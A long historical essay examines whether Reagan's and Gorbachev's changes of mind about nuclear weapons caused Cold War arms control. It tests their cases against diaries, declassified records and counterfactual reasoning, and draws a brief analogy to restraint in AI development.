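# Whether changing a few leaders' minds can bring restraint: nuclear arms control and AI

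## What counts as a leader's conversion, and how its effect can be tested

Nuclear arms control consists of agreed or reciprocal limits on making, testing, holding or using nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all of these weapons, and from the early 1960s their governments accepted a series of limits on them. Scholars' explanations for those limits include cost, public protest, changes in technology and the beliefs of individual leaders. In the strongest version of this last explanation, a few people controlled the arsenals, and some of them, above all the US president Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, came to fear the weapons they commanded. On this view, their beliefs were the decisive reason for agreements that earlier leaders had failed to reach.

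If this explanation is right, it also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies and governments build or regulate the most capable AI systems, and they could choose AI restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or forgoing the development or release of more capable systems. Commentators already draw the parallel. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, ran an opinion essay in May 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing and their governments had announced a dialogue on AI. The essay compared this prospect with the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal to eliminate nuclear weapons but left without an agreement. It based its optimism on the temperaments and political standing of Trump and Xi, and gave no evidence that either man had changed his mind about AI.

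### Deterrence and the forms of restraint

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. In the nuclear arms race that followed, each government enlarged its arsenal, partly in response to the other, until the two held tens of thousands of warheads. Both relied on deterrence, in which a government does not attack because it expects retaliation that would outweigh any gain. Deterrence requires weapons that would survive a surprise attack, and both countries had far more than they needed for that. In the 1980s, a book project at Harvard's Belfer Center illustrated this by imagining both arsenals cut in half. Each side would still have had thousands of strategic warheads and could still have destroyed the other's society. A leader could therefore sign a large reduction without giving up any belief about deterrence, so a signature alone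 is weak evidence of a change of mind.

Forms of restraint differ in how much one person can do alone. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, and in the United States two thirds of the Senate must approve it. Arms control treaties usually provide for verification, ways for each party to check that the others comply, such as inspections or satellite observation. In a reciprocal unilateral step, one government withdraws or cuts weapons on its own authority and invites the other to follow, as George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev did with many short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. A moratorium is a suspension of some activity, typically testing, which a government can announce and end as it chooses. Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests from 1985 to 1987 without waiting for the United States to do the same. He also accepted American scientists and seismic equipment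 near Soviet test sites, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*. A moratorium requires fewer people's consent than a treaty, so it is better evidence of what the leader personally wanted, but it is also easier to abandon.

### What a conversion is

Personal conversion here means a lasting change in what a leader believes or gives priority to, as distinct from a change in policy alone. It has three forms, which may occur together:

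- A new belief: a leader who thought that one side could win a nuclear war concludes that neither could.
- An old belief that becomes urgent: a leader who has always disliked nuclear weapons moves them to the top of the agenda, perhaps after an accident, a military exercise or a frightening briefing.
- A new view of the adversary: a leader who assumed that the other side was planning an attack concludes that it fears one.

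Each form of conversion leaves different evidence for historians. A new belief will usually contradict something the leader said or wrote earlier. When an old belief becomes urgent, there is no such contradiction, so historians have to look at how the leader spent time, whom the leader appointed and what the leader was prepared to concede. Judging Reagan's case depends partly on whether his belief was new or had only become more urgent. For a new view of the adversary, the useful records show how the leader interpreted the other side's moves.

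Political scientists have mostly studied such changes as learning, which roughly means a change in beliefs that follows from experience or from observing events. Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguished simple learning, in which leaders adapt their means but keep their goals, from complex learning, in which their goals or priorities change. A government that moves its missiles from vulnerable silos to submarines has learned in the simple sense. Complex learning is closer to conversion, as when a leader stops regarding nuclear superiority as worth having.

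Nye found different degrees of learning in five areas of the US–Soviet nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. He also concluded that learning and regimes, the rules and expectations that governments build up around an issue, influenced each other. This complicates the strong claim, because changes in leaders' beliefs may result from living under an agreement as well as lead them to sign one.

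Neither learning nor conversion has to be an improvement. In *Learning and foreign policy*, a review of research, Jack Levy (1994) listed leaders who had invoked the "lessons of Munich" when deciding whether to fight, including Truman in Korea, Eden in Suez and Johnson in Vietnam. He judged that inferences from experience often influence policy far more than the evidence warrants, and he treated incorrect learning as an important source of policy change. A leader who becomes frightened of nuclear war may decide that a larger arsenal would be safer. This change is still a conversion, and it counts as evidence about the effects of conversions.

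Several other changes can look like conversion. In a tactical adjustment, a leader changes policy temporarily but keeps the same aims. Nikita Khrushchev often portrayed "peaceful coexistence" as a tool in the struggle against capitalism, whereas *Arms Control* describes Gorbachev's commitment as less tactical and more strategic. In bargaining, a leader makes a concession in return for something and would withdraw it if the other side offered less. In a replacement, a new leader with different beliefs takes office, so the government's policy changes although nobody has changed their mind.

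Levy raised a subtler difficulty, which arises in theories of learning that assume Bayesian updating, where people revise their estimates of probability exactly as new evidence requires. If leaders did this, their beliefs would follow directly from events and would have no independent effect on policy. A leader's change of mind would be sincere, but anyone else in the post who started from the same estimates and saw the same evidence would have changed their mind too.

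### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to separate a conversion that affected policy from one that merely accompanied it:

1. Do private records show that the belief changed?
2. Did the change come before the policy?
3. Did the policy depart from what advisers and interests would predict?
4. Would the person most likely to have held the office instead have done the same?

Private records matter because leaders make public statements for effect. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who studied how leaders perceive one another, distinguished signals from indices. People send signals to influence an audience. Indices carry some inherent evidence, because observers believe they are inseparable from the sender's real capabilities or intentions. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo explain the distinction in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact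 of Bob Jervis*. A speech on the horror of nuclear war is a signal, while a diary entry or the minutes of a closed meeting are closer to an index, although some politicians write their diaries for later readers. Memoirs deserve less weight because their writers already know how events turned out. The work is hard even with good records. Levy warned that measuring the structure of a person's beliefs can be very difficult, take a long time and require a lot of data.

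The order of events matters because a belief that appears after the policy may only be a justification for it. Jervis found that people crave consistency among their beliefs and avoid inner conflict, so a leader who signs an agreement for budgetary reasons has a motive to start believing in it. Dated documents can often show whether the belief or the policy came first, but even when the belief did, a common cause such as economic strain may have pushed the leader toward both.

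Comparing a policy with what one would predict from advisers and interests is informative only if circumstances leave leaders a choice. Jervis thought they usually do. Winston Churchill warned about Germany soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain did not reach similar conclusions until March 1939. One also could not predict American officials' recommendations on Berlin, Korea or Cuba from the posts they held.

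It is hard to decide what "interests" predict. Jervis (2021), in *The Trump Experiment Revisited*, discussed the tariffs of Trump's first term. Most of organised business opposed them, and standard theories of American policymaking would have predicted that business would prevail. Jervis acknowledged the obvious reply that a larger and more diffuse group of voters wanted protection and had helped elect Trump. An analyst who chooses between the two groups after the fact can make almost any policy look bold or predictable, so the prediction has to be made beforehand. Leaders also choose many of their advisers, so a president whose staff agree with a policy may have picked them for that reason.

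### The replacement test

The last of the four questions is the replacement test, which rests on the political scientist Fred Greenstein's distinction between action dispensability and actor dispensability. The first concerns whether the outcome would have been the same without the leader's action, and the second concerns whether another person in the same position would have acted the same way. Suppose a leader halts nuclear testing. If the rival continues to test and no agreement follows, the action made little difference, even if few other leaders would have taken it. If the halt leads to a treaty, but any plausible leader facing the same economic pressure would have ordered it, the action mattered but the leader's identity did not. To credit an agreement to a personal conversion, one has to show that both the action and the actor mattered.

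Greenstein thought that leaders matter under some circumstances and not others. Stephen Benedict Dyson, a political scientist at the University of Connecticut, describes two extremes in which individual leaders matter little. In routine business, they act as interchangeable functionaries. In an extreme emergency, when "the room is on fire" in Jervis's phrase, everyone runs for the door. Individual differences matter most between these extremes, where several reasonable options are open. Arms control negotiations usually belong there, since governments can prolong, narrow or drop them without immediate disaster.

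A leader's effect has to be measured against a realistic alternative. Gautam Mukunda defined a leader's impact as the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the most likely alternative leader (Leading Blog, *Do Leaders Really Matter?*, 2012). Nye applied the same idea to American presidents in a talk, *Presidential Leadership and the Creation of the American Era* (Carnegie Council, 2013). He replaced a president who had made a crucial decision with the next most likely person and held everything else constant.

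The comparison depends heavily on when one leader is substituted for another. Reagan's alternative is Jimmy Carter in 1980 and Walter Mondale in 1984. Mondale advocated a freeze on deploying new weapons, so one cannot assume that he would have done less than Reagan. It is harder to judge whether he could have obtained both Soviet agreement and sixty-seven votes in the Senate.

The test is a counterfactual, as *Counterfactuals and Causal Inference* uses the word. It compares the real world with an imagined one in which some key feature is absent or different. Careful people can disagree about what would have happened in the imagined world. Frank Harvey has argued that Al Gore, had he won the presidency in 2000, would also have taken the United States to war in Iraq. Richard Ned Lebow of Dartmouth College praised Harvey's method but acknowledged that some readers would not accept the conclusion.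 A leader's effect may also be a matter of degree. In The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?*, Nye suggested that structural forces would probably have produced some form of American primacy in the twentieth century whoever was president, but that leaders strongly affected its timing and type. A replacement for Reagan or Gorbachev might have reached an agreement years later, or a smaller one.

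### Why famous successes cannot settle the matter

Reagan and Gorbachev attract attention because agreements followed their changes of mind, and selecting cases this way can make a conversion look like a cause even if it wasn't. Suppose twenty leaders came to fear nuclear weapons and two of them signed major agreements, while two of another twenty who felt no such fear signed similar ones. Anyone who studied only the two fearful signatories would see a treaty follow a conversion both times, but across all forty, the fearful leaders were no more likely to sign. A fair assessment has to include leaders who changed their minds and achieved nothing, as well as leaders who signed without changing their minds.

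Adding cases helps but does not remove the problem, because there are few leaders to compare and they differ in many ways at once. Jervis had spent decades arguing that leaders' perceptions shape international politics, but in his 2013 article "Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?" he set out the limits of even well-structured comparisons and counterfactuals, as Casler and Yarhi-Milo recount in Gavin's roundtable. After reviewing American presidents since the Cold War, he concluded that one cannot clearly infer that their individual differences played a large role in US foreign policy. This is a reason for caution about Reagan, but it bears less directly on Gorbachev, who worked in a different political system and answered to a much smaller circle.

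Nobody can re-run history with a different leader, but an unusual leader offers a rough substitute. Writing in 2017 for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, Jervis argued that every new leader is a test of whether individuals matter, and that Trump was more of an outlier than earlier presidents. In 2021 he described the results as muddy, partly because Trump was inexperienced in managing a large organisation and appointed many people who did not share his views. Jervis expected presidents to have the most influence on the issues they cared about most, when they had like-minded subordinates and sympathetic agencies. Trade and immigration came closest to meeting these conditions, and policy on both changed sharply. Trump failed to improve relations with Russia, which he wanted to do but most of his senior appointees did not.

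North Korea is the closest of Jervis's examples to nuclear arms control. Trump opened negotiations with a summit meeting, which Jervis thought no previous president would have done. His doubtful advisers and his worried allies in Seoul and Tokyo had little effect on that choice, so the individual mattered by the replacement test. But little came of the talks, which Jervis attributed to North Korea's own power and preferences.

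## Reagan's fear of nuclear war in diaries and declassified records

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 intending to rebuild American military power, and he appointed many people who distrusted arms control. In November 1985 he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva, where they jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. A popular account attributes this change to events in the autumn of 1983. Within a few weeks, Reagan watched a television film about nuclear war and attended a briefing on American war plans, and the Soviet Union put some air units on alert in response to an exercise by the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). Reagan's diary and declassified records help establish the order of events, and they support only part of this account.

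### The build-up and the early statements

Reagan inherited a NATO plan to base 572 intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet missiles aimed at the region. On 18 November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which he would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union withdrew its newest missiles, the SS-20s (introduction to *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Officials whom the historian Lawrence Wittner later interviewed for an article in Boston Review disagreed about the offer's purpose. Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the administration had wanted the talks to fail so that the deployment could go ahead, but others denied this. Richard Perle, who devised the offer, recalled that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had resisted it because he feared the Soviets would accept.

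An offer with such mixed motives is poor evidence of what the president believed, and his own words are more useful. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, which the Reagan Library has published in full, he said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age had been obliged to accept that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. But he spent most of the address arguing for more weapons. He said that the United States had let the military balance slip during the 1970s, and that a freeze on both arsenals would preserve the Soviet advantage.

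Reagan used the phrase in this address eighteen months before he saw the film, so the film did not prompt it. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) mistakenly places his first use in Tokyo in November 1983, a month after he saw it.

In early 1983 Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons led him to a policy of his own. On 11 February he had lunch with the Joint Chiefs of Staff for nearly two hours, most of it spent discussing the MX, a new land-based missile. His diary entry for that day ends with a "super idea" from the lunch, which was to research a defensive weapon that could make nuclear weapons obsolete, so that the government would protect its people instead of avenging them. On 8 March, in the speech that called the Soviet Union an evil empire, he also called for the eventual elimination of all nuclear weapons. On 23 March he presented the research programme to the public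 in his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983). He acknowledged that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he no longer wanted to depend on it.

Reagan's wish to escape nuclear danger led him to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which Soviet and East European planners saw as a threat. According to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), their worst case was that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal in a first strike and SDI would stop whatever survived.

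### The film, the exercise and the briefing

At Camp David on 10 October 1983, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, and which ABC planned to broadcast on 20 November. In his diary entry for 10 October, he called the film powerfully done and very effective, and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had so far sold none of the 25 advertising spots and said he could see why. He could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes", but his own reaction was that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Miles quotes the remark about depression but not the one about deterrence, in which Reagan took the film as support for the policy he already had.

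Reagan's public language on arms reduction had softened before he saw the film. In a *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction* on 16 July 1983, he quoted at length from John F. Kennedy's 1963 speech on peace. Relations worsened sharply on 1 September, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. But in a second radio address on arms reduction, on 22 October, Reagan said that no issue concerned him more or had taken up more of his time.

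The NATO exercise Able Archer 83 ran from 7 to 11 November. It was a command-post exercise, in which staffs practise decisions and communications without moving armies. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington, has published the scenario. In it, Soviet-led forces invade West Germany and use chemical weapons. NATO commanders get permission for a limited nuclear strike on Eastern Europe, and when the invasion continues they launch a much larger one. Reagan did not take part in the exercise. According to Miles, the president's foreign policy staff at the National Security Council kept him and other senior figures out so that Soviet observers would recognise it as a rehearsal.

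Reagan spent most of that week travelling in Asia. On 16 November, two days after his return, he wrote in his diary about meeting Secretary of State George Shultz to discuss a "pipe line outside the bureaucracy" for direct contact with the Soviets (reproduced in National Security Archive, 2013). On 18 November he described the Soviets as "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should assure them, without being soft, that nobody intended to attack. He dismissed *The Day After* as propaganda. Shultz was to appear on ABC straight after the broadcast and argue that the film "shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

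The same entry mentions "a most sobering experience" in the White House situation room, where Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. Reagan had requested the plan in October 1981, and the Chiefs had spent two years preparing it. The briefing took place a week after Able Archer ended, so it could not have affected his view of the exercise while it was under way.

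On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech on relations with the Soviet Union. He said the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war and reducing arms, and that he supported a zero option for all nuclear weapons. Wittner reports that officials had discouraged such a radical approach and that Reagan wrote the speech's emotional conclusion himself.

### How dangerous Able Archer was

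Parts of the Soviet military did react to the exercise. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, with some aircraft armed and ready to take off within thirty minutes. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the American alert level because he thought the evidence was too thin. He became uneasy as he learned more over the following years. In January 1989, shortly before retiring from government, he wrote in a memorandum that he was no longer sure what he would have advised if he had known everything at the time. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, in its documentary history of the Reagan years, prints the memorandum at length.

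Perroots's protest prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House. Its staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. The board's report of February 1990, which the National Security Archive (2015) obtained after twelve years of requests, concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board listed more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, a week-long halt to other flying and the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them. It also criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984, in which analysts had confidently ruled out any genuine Soviet fear of imminent conflict. The board itself wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack,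 and admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

Miles searched the archives of the Soviet Union's allies and found no sign that political leaders expected an attack. The East German military knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, met four days after the exercise and discussed domestic business. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the scenario reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. Miles also shows that RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a surprise attack, was still at the research stage in 1983, and that its designers did not settle its list of 292 indicators until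 1986. Those who argue that the exercise nearly led to war cite the project as part of their evidence.

His case has gaps, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and much of the Soviet testimony dates from years later. Nate Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, notes that Soviet officers knew the manoeuvres as Autumn Forge, the larger series to which Able Archer belonged. A witness who did not remember the name "Able Archer" may therefore still have remembered the events. In a 1990 interview, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet General Staff, did not recognise the name, but he described Autumn Forge as one of the most dangerous NATO exercises. He had felt no immediate threat of war in 1983, although he had thought that the United States might eventually start one.

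On the evidence so far, Miles is more convincing than the board about the Soviet leadership, because nothing found suggests that anyone in the Politburo considered a pre-emptive strike. The board is more informative about the air forces. Commanders in Central Europe took precautions that could have become dangerous if Perroots had recommended matching them.

Reagan's fear could affect policy even if the danger was small, because a president acts on the risk he perceives. He only had to conclude that frightened people with little time might misread each other, not that war had nearly begun in November 1983. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, held much the same view. In June 1983, Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about war through miscalculation. Reagan may have overestimated how much Soviet leaders feared an attack, in which case his mistake made him more willing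 to talk.

### Reversal or long-held aim

In her 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*, the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that American policy turned suddenly from confrontation to dialogue in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so he could not have caused the change. She credited Reagan himself, arguing that the film, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer had made him acutely aware that a nuclear war might start by accident.

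Fischer is right that the American position softened before Gorbachev arrived, but the dates weaken her explanation of why. Jack Matlock joined the National Security Council staff some months before he drafted the January speech, and officials told him then that they wanted him because the president had decided it was time to negotiate with the Soviets. Able Archer is also an unlikely cause because, according to the *Editorial Note*, American intelligence agencies paid little attention to the Soviet reaction in November 1983. According to a State Department memorandum of May 1984, British concerns prompted the detailed American review. The British had a source inside the KGB, Oleg Gordievsky.

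Robert McFarlane, national security adviser at the time, gave two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In December 1988, according to a memorandum in CIA files, he said that Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. He said the January speech was part of this plan and was not prompted by Gordievsky's reports or the Soviet talk of war. In 2009 McFarlane recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during the trip to Asia. The 1988 account is closer to the events and fits better with what American agencies knew in November 1983, so it deserves more weight on the question of timing.

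Paul Lettow, a historian who later worked on the National Security Council staff, writes in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2006) that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons from 1945 onwards. That December Reagan, then a film actor, planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally, but his studio forbade it. By 1963 he was arguing that an arms race would strain the Soviet economy until Soviet leaders agreed to deep reductions. When scientists briefed him on missile defence in 1967, he liked the idea but did not endorse their designs, because the interceptors carried nuclear warheads. On this reading, Reagan saw the build-up and SDI as steps toward abolition, and his aims did not essentially change in 1983.

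Lettow gave this account in a sympathetic lecture on Reagan's birthday, but documents released later have strengthened it. James Graham Wilson, a State Department historian who edits the official records of the period, was sceptical when he first read Lettow's book. In *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (2025), he explains that twenty years in the archives persuaded him. He cites the minutes of a closed meeting on 17 December 1984, which record the president's goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

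Melvyn Leffler, a historian at the University of Virginia, also believes that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and that, from his first days in office, he wanted to talk to Soviet leaders. But while Lettow argues that Reagan set out to win the Cold War, Leffler argues in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that he wanted above all to end it, and that he gradually learned to understand how Soviet leaders saw the United States. As evidence of this empathy, Leffler quotes a passage in which Reagan says he was surprised to find people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy "genuinely afraid of America and Americans". Leffler attributes the passage to Reagan's diary, but it comes from Reagan's 1990 memoir.

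Reagan was much less certain at the time than his memoir suggests. In November 1983 he called the Soviets paranoid. In March 1984 he went into a meeting with his ambassador to Moscow, Arthur Hartman, carrying a card with the question of whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were producing propaganda. On 14 June he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were plotting against the United States, but that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to explore this face to face with Konstantin Chernenko, who had succeeded Andropov in February. These notes contradict McFarlane's recollection that Reagan thought Soviet fear was either something to ignore or a pretence. They also show that his view changed more slowly and hesitantly than the memoir describes.

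The records fit two of the three forms of conversion, an old belief that became more urgent and a tentative new view of the adversary. They do not fit the third, a new belief about nuclear war. The urgency was already building by the spring and summer of 1983. The film and the briefing probably added to it, but Reagan did not mention any change of policy in his notes on the film.

### Protest, Shultz and negotiation from strength

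Public protest explains much of what Reagan said about nuclear war, and some of what his government did. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which wanted both countries to stop adding to their arsenals, had the support of the Democratic Party. McFarlane told Wittner that the White House saw the campaign as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. From the spring of 1982 McFarlane sent officials around the country to argue against it, and Reagan gave his address on nuclear war that April. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration proposed, and officials found that they needed a credible arms control policy to get even those. In the summer of 1984 Reagan's campaign strategists considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" and thought that Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent, was close enough to win.

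These pressures make Reagan's public speeches weak evidence of his beliefs, but he was not writing for voters when he wrote about Soviet fears in his diary. The December 1984 minutes date from six weeks after he won his last election. Wittner replies that Congress and the European allies kept up the pressure after the election, and Shultz did warn Reagan that Congress would not pay for key weapons without meaningful negotiations. That gave Reagan a good reason to negotiate, but it does not explain why he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, which was far more than Congress or the allies required.

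Shultz is a plausible alternative source of the new policy, but his main contribution was probably to turn Reagan's existing wish to negotiate into policy. He became secretary of state in 1982, and in March 1983 he sent Reagan a memorandum on improving relations with Moscow. That same month he persuaded Reagan to set the zero option aside and propose equal numbers of missiles on each side. Reagan already wanted direct contact when Shultz pushed him toward it. But Leffler observes that Reagan was poor at getting his advisers to do things they disputed or disliked, so he might have achieved little without a secretary of state who agreed with him.

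Another view is that Reagan did not change his mind. He had said for years that the Soviets would make concessions only to a stronger United States, and by 1984 he could claim to have rebuilt its strength. McFarlane's 1988 account and Lettow's history both support this view, which explains why Reagan could defend the build-up and call for the abolition of nuclear weapons in the same speech. It doesn't explain as well his growing interest in Soviet fears, an interest that was not part of the original plan. The rebuilding was also incomplete. Shultz complained that the political climate kept the United States from matching the Soviet Union in land-based missiles, and Wittner argues that this weakness was a reason to seek an agreement.

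### Advisers, likely replacements and a Soviet partner

Reagan's case has a mixed result on the four questions asked of every case. Private records confirm that he hated nuclear weapons, but the only changes they show are in the urgency of that hatred and in his view of the Soviets. His hatred of the weapons long predated the policy. His new sympathy for Soviet fears appeared in the diary two months before the January speech, by which time the move toward negotiation had already begun.

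Reagan's advisers were largely willing to talk to the Soviet Union, but he departed from them on abolishing nuclear weapons and on SDI. On 19 November 1983, Matlock held the first of a series of Saturday breakfasts for senior officials, including Shultz, Weinberger, McFarlane and Vice President George H. W. Bush. Despite sharp differences, they agreed to seek lower levels of arms and a minimum of trust, and not to try to bring the Soviet Union down. Shultz was the only senior figure who sympathised with abolition, according to Lettow, and others tried to dissuade Reagan or to make the goal unattainable. Reagan had prepared the SDI announcement with a very small group, leaving out the State and Defense Departments because he expected them to obstruct it. Abolition and SDI are therefore much better evidence of his personal influence than the conciliatory tone of January 1984.

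The replacement test supports the same conclusion. In a 1985 document that Miles found in a Moscow archive, Soviet experts on the United States wrote that American policy would have been the same under a second Carter term. If they were right, the confrontation of the early 1980s did not depend on Reagan. Mondale supported the freeze and would surely have tried to negotiate. Bush would have become president if Reagan had died when he was shot in March 1981. Leffler counts Bush among the many advisers who did not share Reagan's sense of the opportunity that Gorbachev offered. Several plausible presidents would therefore have reopened talks by the mid-1980s, but Carter, Mondale and Bush probably would not have sought to abolish all nuclear weapons.

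Leffler adds that Reagan's reputation for toughness gave him room that a Democrat would have lacked. This advantage came from his anti-communist record, not his fear of nuclear war. Another hard-line president would have had the same advantage but might not have wanted to use it for disarmament. Mondale would have wanted to pursue disarmament, but without Reagan's standing. Reagan's belief therefore mattered partly because he was in a better political position to act on it.

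Reagan's fear of nuclear war had not yet led to limits on any weapons. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Andropov in February 1984 and Chernenko in March 1985, and Reagan met none of them as president. Lettow writes that Reagan expected little progress with that generation of leaders. The lack of a stable Soviet partner helps explain why his wish to negotiate had produced so little in four years, though it does not explain the wish itself.

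At Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev spent much of their time alone together and argued mainly about SDI. Their joint statement included proposals for treaties on intermediate-range and strategic weapons. It also included the sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won, which Reagan had been using since April 1982 and which Gorbachev now endorsed after eight months as Soviet leader.

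## Gorbachev, his scientific advisers and the road to the 1987 missile treaty

When Gorbachev endorsed that sentence at Geneva, one of Reagan's advisers took it for a major reversal of Soviet policy. But the historian Vladislav Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. Soviet leaders were also determined to keep parity, a nuclear force equal to the American one, whatever it cost. In the two years after Geneva, Gorbachev gave up this requirement, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

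### How expert advice reached a Soviet leader

Gorbachev learned about nuclear policy late in his career. He had risen as a party official in a farming region, and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and the general secretary kept the details of nuclear policy to themselves until Ustinov died in December 1984. In *Political learning by doing*, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein (1994) describes Gorbachev as a relatively uncommitted thinker, with few settled views on security to defend. She argues that he was open to experts, that his plans for domestic reform gave him a strong motive to learn, and that he revised his view of Soviet security by trial and error, learning mostly from failures.

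Soviet experts already knew some of what Gorbachev had to learn. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 of a nuclear war in Europe. Official plans assumed that Soviet-led armies would advance 150 kilometres a day. The studies found that the armies could not advance even 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. The planners could not turn this finding into policy because Communist Party doctrine required every scenario to end in victory. A handful of party secretaries and the defence minister decided to deploy the SS-20, the medium-range missile that prompted NATO to deploy its own. A party official who worked on the defence industry recalled that they took no expert advice.

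Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, explains in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) why the same system later gave a few experts so much influence. He studied the contacts that Soviet scientists and doctors had built with Western colleagues since the 1950s. In the United States, scientists could take an argument to Congress, the press or a rival agency, but their opponents could use the same routes to block it. Soviet scientists had almost no route except through the top leadership, but a leader who agreed with them could order the change without first building a coalition for it. Jeffrey Checkel argues in a 1993 article in *World Politics* that Soviet specialists had developed the ideas behind Gorbachev's "new thinking", but that these ideas affected policy only when individuals promoted them at a moment when leaders were looking for something new.

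After Geneva, Gorbachev brought several such people into his inner group of advisers. They included the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, and Georgi Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States. All three knew Western scientists and arms control advocates. Zubok thinks these contacts were probably partly manipulative, since Soviet officials used them to reach members of the Western public who supported a nuclear freeze, but he also finds that the Soviets were genuinely looking for allies.

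### The test moratorium and the abolition plan

The first result was the moratorium on nuclear testing, which lasted from 6 August 1985 until February 1987. Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes, credits the transnational disarmament movement with the idea and especially with persuading Gorbachev to continue when the Americans refused to join. The movement's scientists also addressed a practical problem, which was that distant seismic instruments can miss small underground explosions that nearby ones would detect. In July 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2026) treats this as a dramatic demonstration that the Soviet Union would accept verification on its own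 territory.

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage the United States and the Soviet Union would halve the weapons that could reach each other's territory, remove their medium-range missiles from Europe and stop testing. The plan came from the military rather than from Gorbachev and his reformist aides, although it looks like the work of a converted leader. Savranskaya and Blanton trace it to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, who had a small group of officers draft it in secret in the spring and summer of 1985. He held it back until after the Geneva summit, when the drafters judged that Gorbachev would be receptive.

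The officers had their own reasons. Without nuclear weapons in Europe, the Soviet Union would have kept its larger conventional forces and no longer faced the Pershing II, an American missile in West Germany that Soviet leaders believed could hit Moscow within minutes. Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant the following month, later dismissed the plan as mostly military propaganda, but at the time he was impressed. He wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race no matter what, and that Gorbachev saw no risk in this because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. Records published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that many officials in Washington also called the plan propaganda, but that Reagan welcomed it.

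### Chernobyl and the end of parity

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine. It released over four hundred times more radioactive material than the Hiroshima bomb, according to Hunt and Reynolds in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*. Gorbachev told the Politburo that after "just a puff" everyone could feel what a nuclear war would be like, and asked his colleagues to imagine one in crowded Europe.

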